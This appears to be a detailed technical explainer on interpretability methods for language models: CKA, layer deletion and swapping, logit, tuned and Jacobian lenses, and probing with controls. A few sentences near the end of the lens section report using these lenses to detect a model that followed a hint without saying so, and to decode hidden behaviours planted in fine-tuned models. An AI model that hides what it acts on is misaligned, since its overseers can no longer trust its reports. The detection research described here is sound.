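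In GPT-2 small, the main risk is that CKA overstates the similarity between layers, because the first token's massive activations appear in many of them. If one row out of 14 had length 3,000 in both matrices, and the other rows had length 100 and were unrelated, CKA would still be above 0.99. Leaving out the first token is an obvious precaution. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compares only the rank order of similarities, so the number of outliers limits how much they can distort the result, however extreme they are.

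### Deleting and swapping layers

Another approach is to delete or swap layers and see whether the predictions get worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, testing all four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream skipped it, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers lost less.

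The first layer was the main exception, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding. In GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP also creates the massive activations that later layers depend on, which may explain some of the damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Earlier work on image models had found similar robustness in networks with residual connections but not in networks without them. This makes sense because deleting a layer from a residual network removes one term from a sum, whereas deleting one from an ordinary network gives the next layer an input unlike any it received in training.

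Swapping two neighbouring middle layers harmed the model less than deleting one. If layer 7 depended heavily on layer 6's output, swapping them should have done a lot of harm, so neighbouring layers must do much of their work independently. Their work isn't necessarily the same, because two layers could write entirely different features and still work in either order.

*No Free Swap* (2026) extended the test to all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium. It measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. Layers 4 and 5, counting from 0, were the most interchangeable pair, with an average divergence of 0.036. Most pairs within layers 3 to 12 stayed below 0.10, while layer 0 and the last layers were less interchangeable with the others. The paper suggests that the middle layers repeatedly perform roughly the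 same kind of refinement. It also calls redundancy "protocol-dependent", which the gap between deletion and swapping in Lad and colleagues' results illustrates.

### Four proposed stages

From these results and some further measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens; deleting the first layer is disastrous |
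| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probes for various properties improve, but there is little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

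"Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons contribute to predicting the next token, so removing a few does little harm to the prediction. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and averages over a million tokens may hide that the model processes particular kinds of token quite differently.

GPT-2's last layers also fit the scheme imperfectly. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions, as one might expect if the final layer had a special role, but left GPT-2's largely intact. In most models, attention contributes less relative to the MLPs as depth increases, but in GPT-2 its share jumps again in the final layer. Lad and colleagues suspect this is related to GPT-2's use of the same weights for embedding and unembedding, but they did not test it.

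### Whether later layers do new work

A layer can be important to the prediction without any later layer building on it. To measure how much later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much every later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later updates much more than skipping one in the second half, but the late layers mattered just as much for the prediction. The late layers seem to make separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities, which would explain why their order hardly matters.

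In a second version of the test, they skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, because later tokens can use a layer's output only through the attention blocks above it, and layers near the top have few blocks above them. But the architecture doesn't make a sharp drop in the middle unavoidable.

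If models solved problems step by step through their layers, they should use the later layers more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues saw no such shift, either with harder maths problems or with questions that required more steps of reasoning, though they had only 20 examples per level. They also found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer architecture doesn't rule out solving problems this way.

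Finally, they trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they took to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the error measure depends mainly on the directions with the largest values. The larger model could do something new in a small part of its activations without much effect on the score.

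### Why middle layers often work best for other tasks

People often use a model's activations as a summary of a text, for instance to sort documents by topic, and they usually take them from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The last layer is used to predict the next token, so it may drop information useful for other tasks.

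Skean and colleagues offer a further explanation based on compression. They take the same table of dot products that CKA uses, find its eigenvalues, and compute the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Entropy is low when the tokens vary along only a few directions. In Pythia it dips in the middle layers, and they argue that the model is filtering out noise there while keeping what matters. But in BERT, which reads text in both directions, entropy stays high throughout, and its middle layers beat its last layer too. Compression can't be the whole story.

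The dip may have nothing to do with filtering. If one token's row is much larger than the rest, a single eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the total, so entropy falls even if the other tokens remain as varied as before. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports that later work by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip to massive activations.

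### Ambiguous words: similar rows, different predictions

Scott and colleagues studied words such as "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They put each word into sentences that called for different meanings and compared its rows. They also applied the unembedding to the rows at every layer and compared the resulting predictions. These are the averages for 167 pairs in GPT-2 small, where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

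| Layers of GPT-2 small | Cosine distance between the rows | KL divergence between the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.069 | 2.08 |
| Middle five | 0.215 | 10.70 |
| Last three | 0.167 | 16.45 |

In the last layers, the rows' cosine similarity rises while their predictions move further apart. The other two models showed the same pattern. This is possible because cosine weights all directions equally, while the unembedding weights some more than others. Suppose two rows are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and only the third coordinate affects the choice between two tokens, with a weight of 30. The cosine is 0.28, but the predictions are identical. If later layers turn the rows into (0.99, 0, 0.14) and (0.99, 0, −0.14), the cosine rises to 0.96, but the odds are now about 67 to 1 for the first token in one row and about 67 to 1 for the second token in the other.

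Scott and colleagues did not correct for the general rise in cosine near the end of GPT-2, where rogue dimensions make even unrelated words look alike, so some of the convergence has nothing to do with ambiguity. Their description of the prediction step also doesn't mention a final normalisation. If they left it out, the late KL values would be inflated, because rows get longer with depth and longer rows give more extreme predictions.

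The sentences are a problem too. In the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the sentences differ only after "pen", so GPT-2's row for that word is exactly the same in both. In other pairs, the words before the ambiguous one differ, and the distance may reflect those words more than the meaning.

In a separate experiment that did not use cosine similarity, Scott and colleagues took a word's row from one sentence and inserted it into the model's run on another. In the last three layers of GPT-2 small, about 97% of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the sentence the row came from, compared with 34% in the first four layers. A high figure is inevitable at the very end, where the prediction depends only on that row. Still, they had chosen sentence pairs whose predictions shared fewer than four of the top ten tokens, so the late rows clearly differed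 in ways that affected the predictions.

### What "layer 6 resembles layer 7" means

A high similarity score for layers 6 and 7 of GPT-2 small is evidence that the strongest patterns in one matrix are also present in the other, but it is weaker evidence that the two share subtle patterns. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA but made it significantly harder for probes to recover information.

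The similarity score of 0.98 also compares running totals, and layer 7 inherits most of its total from layer 6. Finding out whether layer 7 repeats layer 6's work requires comparing the updates the two layers write, and finding out whether the model needs layer 7 requires deleting it. To interpret the score itself, it is useful to replace layer 7's update with a random one of the same length and measure the similarity again. If the
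result is also 0.98, the resemblance comes from the residual connection.

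## Reading intermediate layers as vocabulary words

A lens applies GPT-2 small's final step (the unembedding), or an adjusted version of it, to an earlier layer. This turns a row of 768 numbers into a ranked list of words, which gives information about the layer's contents that a similarity score between two layers doesn't.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post about GPT-2. To use it on the Mary and John prompt, one takes the last row after layer 6, say, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding and sorts the 50,257 resulting logits. With $h_\ell$ as a column vector, so that matrices stand on its left,

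$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}_f(h_\ell)\big).$$

Converting the output of layer 6 into vocabulary scores gives the prediction GPT-2 would make if every later block added nothing. Repeating the calculation at each layer shows how the prediction changes. In a test on 60 prompts, GPT-2 small's final top token had a median rank of 43 at the earliest layer and was at or near the top in the last few. Much of the early success comes from a built-in preference for common words, which makes GPT-2 seem to have roughly the right answer almost immediately.

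*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. The residual connection makes this plausible, since it carries each block's output forward unchanged. But only the last layers have to match the unembedding, so earlier layers can store "Mary" along any direction that later blocks can use.

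Suppose the unembedding reads "Mary" along (1, 0) and "John" along (0, 1), while a middle layer stores "Mary" along (0, 1) and later layers rotate it into place. Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives the row (0, 2) a score of 0 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", which is the wrong way round. Multiplying the row by the missing rotation first fixes the reading:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

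The logit lens is least reliable in early layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that it favours some tokens regardless of the input and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. It works fairly well on GPT-2.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning the missing map in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Each layer gets a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which translate its rows before the usual readout:

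$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

For GPT-2 small, that is 590,592 new numbers per layer. The language model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts only the translators, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell}\big)\big].$$

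Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters and found the tuned lens more predictive, more reliable and less biased than the logit lens.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) follows predictions through four models, including GPT-2 XL, by reading their intermediate layers as vocabulary words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia were the top prediction in more than 75% of readouts at the first layer, but in only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early top predictions had changed by the last layer. GPT-2 XL showed a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them using context in later layers.

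The common words in early readouts could come from the translator rather than the model. The translator is trained to match the model's final prediction, so when an early layer contains little useful information, predicting common words works best. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining the lens with updates for the most common token made 1,000 times rarer, and that token still dominated the early readouts. This result makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses an early guess.

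Their evidence is better for later layers. They copied activations from a sentiment task into a run on multiple-choice questions. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when they copied at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a late one. The change occurred at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the valid options moving to the top of the model's predictions.

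A more basic objection is that the tuned lens may learn to skip ahead to the model's answer, hiding the intermediate step that a researcher wanted to see. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first work out "spider" and then "8". If rows that contain "spider" usually end up producing "8" in such sentences, the training objective rewards a translator for producing "8" directly from the "spider" row.

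### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) replaced the trained translator with an average of derivatives. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what the model becomes more likely to say when an activation changes slightly.

A change to the row at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining blocks and shifts the final row at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, and its matrix of slopes is the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$. In GPT-2 small, this matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, and each entry gives the effect of one input coordinate on one output coordinate.

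A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's general tendency to produce certain words with the use the model makes of it in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took an average. With $D_p(t,t')$ for the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$ in prompt $p$, they averaged over 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text and over every pair of positions in which $t'$ does not come before $t$:

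$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t\le t'}{\text{mean}}\; D_p(t,t').$$

The readout then replaces every later layer with this single matrix:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}_f(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the spider example, slightly strengthening the "spider" signal in a thousand ordinary texts would mostly make the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or a few words later. It would rarely make "8" more likely, because few of those texts contain questions about legs. The J-lens can therefore show the intermediate step, which the tuned lens would skip.

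Averaging lets the lens apply across inputs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a modified Jacobian to reproduce a model's computation almost exactly, but the resulting map is valid only for one input.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. The J-lens readings were mostly noise until about layer 38, coherent from there to layer 92, and then switched to the next token. In the coherent range, the top words were often in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word at several layers.

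These boundaries could be artefacts of the lens, so they also looked for a boundary without using the lens. They blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something seems to change at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain readable information.

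### Testing whether the model uses the decoded words

A word in a readout shows at most that the information is present. To test whether Claude used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the middle of the computation. Each token has its own J-lens vector, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. Put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$. The swap is

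$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each vector $h$ contains, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then $h'$ contains 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was. On the prompt about legs, this swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

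Across 50 prompts with one unspoken step, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the intermediate word, even if the vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer, "6".

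Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether the J-lens vectors matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. For each intermediate, they built a concept vector by averaging activations over prompts that implied that intermediate. They split this vector into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the concept vector's variance. The table gives results for 90 prompts.

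| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The small J-lens part accounted for most of the swaps' effect. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions that matter for this kind of reasoning, but even the best swaps failed in about 40% of trials.

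A readout alone is weak evidence that the decoded word affects the model's answer. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" inside the model changed the answer when Claude was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language (Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When Claude was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

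They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step prompts fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps. Because the damage was selective, the removal probably didn't disrupt the model as a whole. The unaffected tasks also show that much of the model's computation doesn't depend on anything the J-lens displays.

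### Reviews and refinements

Anthropic invited a public review from an outside researcher, who found the evidence for stored intermediate results convincing but considered the J-lens a rough way to find them. The reviewer expected false positives and recommended using the lens to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them. The reviewer also reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to fit the lens. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate result, so the evidence for separate steps was weaker in Qwen than in Claude.

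According to the review, most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. In Anthropic's tests, a version that counts only effects at the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, though it gave better readings in some earlier layers.

In a separate test, a reader of the review used the J-lens to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B had followed a hint without saying so. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but this difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the J-lens did not raise false alarms more often than chance.

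Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why an average of local slopes can work as a map for whole activations. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the later output is a smooth function $f$ of them, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting linear map. Take $f(h)=h^3$ in one dimension, with $h$ drawn from a standard bell curve. The average slope is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2]=3$, and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]=3$ as well. If $h$ were always 1 or −1, the average slope would still be 3, but the best line would have a slope of 1.

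The result slightly weakens the claim that the J-lens avoids the tuned lens's fault, because the J-lens is also a regression in the Gaussian case. But the theorem treats the output as a function of one row alone. In a transformer, other rows also affect the output. A regression on one row picks up any of their effects that correlate with it, whereas a derivative holds the other rows fixed. The tuned lens also has a different target, the prediction at the current position. Yan and colleagues found that the approximation was worst in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, where the most computation remains.

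They also found that a small minority of position pairs dominated the average, and that using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives improved the readings. Another variant, *R-Lens*, reduces the errors that build up as derivatives are calculated back through the layers. It does this by holding certain quantities constant, such as the number that normalisation divides by. On the "Jordan" token in a sentence about Michael Jordan, it showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't until layer 20. So at least some of the early layers had looked blank because of flaws in the J-lens. The improvement grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested.

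Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined this change with a way of filtering out noisy positions. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and adds the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard bad clusters. It also removes spurious tokens from the readout. They report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

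That comparison needs some care, because the weights come from training on tasks with known intermediate steps. In a more informative test on a different problem, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B and decoded the resulting weight changes into words. In all 12 settings, the J++ lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than a direct logit lens reading did, and in 11 it put such a word in the top ten. The results were mixed when they decoded differences in activations instead.

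All these lenses return single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to express is easy to miss. Patchscopes use a language model to describe an activation, and the description can be several tokens long.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

In an independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2, it performed worse than the logit lens. The comparison used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the full model put first. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with the remaining layer nearly tied. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands.

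A coding error is unlikely to be the reason. With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

However, the score favours the logit lens because it measures how well a lens recovers the final prediction, whereas the J-lens is meant to show concepts that may never appear in the output. A lens that correctly showed "spider" before the model reached "8" would score worse than one that showed "8" straight away. Even in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens hardly ever matched the next token in early layers.

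The test also covered tokens one to five positions further ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the actual tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, so they were thousands of times less likely under the J-lens. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5 to 7 units. These results are harder to excuse because predicting later tokens is closer to the J-lens's purpose, although the test still used words in the text rather than unspoken steps.

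The fit used 30 sequences at first and 150 later, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The small sample probably isn't the main problem, since the larger fit changed little and the J-lens in Qwen worked with 25. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a separate engineering study of GPT-2 medium, found that the matrix changed little after 100 prompts. In that study too, the unmodified J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token.

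The choice of positions made far more difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that Anthropic's code leaves out the first 16 positions of every prompt to avoid attention sinks such as GPT-2's first token. The J-lens's average early-layer rank improved from 8,320 with no positions left out to 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32 left out. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* traces the problem in GPT-2 medium to a few directions that the matrix $J_\ell$ amplifies about ten times as much as the residual connection does, which gives too much weight to punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity, $J_\ell + \lambda I$, improved the scores. Some improvement was guaranteed, because a large enough $\lambda$ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian may add a little information.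 Some of the study's samples had only 32 examples.

The standard J-lens seems to predict GPT-2's output poorly, but whether it can show GPT-2's intermediate steps is still an open question. A better test would use a task that GPT-2 can do and that has a known unspoken step, such as recognising "restaurant" in the misspelling "resturant". Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models store such steps the same way Claude does.

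The GPT-2 test also revealed two ways a lens can score well without reading anything from the activations. The first is through token frequency. The constant $\beta$ in GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a fixed bonus. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Since the right answer is often a common word, any lens that includes the bonus gets some answers nearly right whatever the activations contain.

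Removing the bonus moved the right token's rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still had information about the right token, since 910 is within the top 2% of the vocabulary. Random guessing would give a rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens ranked the right token lower than random guessing would. A useful control is to score a list of tokens sorted by frequency alone and see how much better the lens does.

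GPT-2's outlier columns can also make a lens score misleadingly well. Keeping only the largest 1% of entries in each J-lens matrix made the J-lens score best at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries were in two of the three columns that hold massive activations. The trimmed lens was giving nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt, and that list happened to score well.

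## Training probes to detect chosen properties

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. Probes are useful for properties that no single word expresses, where a lens is little help because it ranks vocabulary words. In the Mary and John prompt, for example, the repeated name is the second of the two names introduced. A researcher could train a probe to find out whether GPT-2 small's activations contain that fact.

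### How to train a probe

The researcher first writes a few thousand similar prompts with many different names. Half repeat the first name introduced, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and half repeat the second. The researcher then runs GPT-2 small on each prompt, saves the 768 numbers in the last row after a chosen layer, and labels them 1 or 0 depending on which name is repeated.

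The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns a row $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the 768 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. A simpler probe needs no training. It averages the rows for each label, uses the difference between the two averages as $w$, and puts the threshold halfway between them.

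The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on new prompts, preferably with new names, and repeats the procedure for every layer. At the embedding layer, accuracy must be 50%, because the last row contains no information about the names yet.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions, because the direction that best predicts a property is not always the one along which the model stores it. Suppose a row has only two coordinates, the property adds $y$ (0 or 1) to the first, and an unrelated signal $n$ is added to both, so that $h = (y+n,\ n)$. The difference of means is (1, 0), the direction along which the property is stored, but projecting $h$ onto it gives the noisy reading $y+n$. Logistic regression would give (1, −1), which reads exactly $y$ because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise.

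### Why training accuracy shows nothing

A linear probe on GPT-2 small has 769 adjustable numbers. Given 769 activations with arbitrary labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, it can fit all of them if it solves

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,769.$$

These are 769 linear equations in 769 unknowns. They have a solution for every possible labelling as long as the points are in general position, which here means that they don't all lie on one flat 767-dimensional surface. A probe trained on labels chosen by coin flips would therefore score 100% on these points. By the same argument, a straight line in two dimensions can separate any three points that aren't in a row, however they are labelled. A line can't always separate four points, for example when one pair of opposite corners of a square has one label and the other pair has the other label.

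More data helps only gradually. With 1,538 points in general position, a linear probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

Testing on new data shows the problem with the coin-flip probe, whose accuracy would drop to about 50%, but it doesn't show when a probe has learned a shortcut that also works on the test data. For example, a probe trained to tag words as nouns or verbs could memorise a tag for each word, which would work on most of the test set because most of its words also occur in the training set.

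### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving every distinct word a random tag. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They measured it on ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags.

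| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the task with random labels, so its high score on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably help.

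Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may be because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

Their method assumes that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look unselective, though the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, and activations do contain the word, so a high score on them partly reflects the activations too.

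A control also has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on those. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

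### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort was needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort by using the probe to compress the labels. In this setup, two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%.

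The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the cost has to cover that as well. In the version that is easiest to use, the sender transmits a small first block of $t_1$ labels without any probe. Both people train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{block } i+1),$$

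where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes most of the blocks cheap, while one that has to memorise stays expensive for longer.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a large nonlinear probe. Sending the roughly 950,000 training labels without a probe would take about 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
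|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took far more bits. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

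Another comparison used a copy of ELMo with random weights in the layers above the embeddings. A probe on that copy tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The code lengths differed much more, at 294,000 bits for the random copy and 192,000 for the trained model. A probe accuracy of 95% can therefore be very weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

ELMo's layer 2 represents parts of speech better than layer 1 when measured by selectivity, but worse when measured by description length. I don't think either safeguard is wrong, because layer 1 makes the tags easier for a probe to read but also makes the words easier for it to memorise.

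### Removing what the probe found

An accurate and selective probe still shows only that the information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses it by deleting it. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction $w$ (scaled to length 1) from every activation,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w,$$

trained a new probe on what was left, removed that direction too, and continued until no linear probe beat guessing. Then they let the model finish its computation. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

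The model was BERT, which also has 768 columns. With its last-layer activations intact, it identified about 94% of words correctly. The input included the words it had to identify, so the task was easier than real prediction.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
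| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase from the last layer, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting any 738 ruins the model.

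Repeated removal can also destroy unrelated information. In the two-coordinate example, the method first deletes the direction (1, −1). The remaining coordinate still contains a trace of $y$ mixed with $n$, so the method deletes that too, leaving nothing. Deleting the difference of means, (1, 0), would have removed $y$ in one step and left $n$ untouched. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that two newer methods, one of them based on class means, are more targeted than repeated removal.

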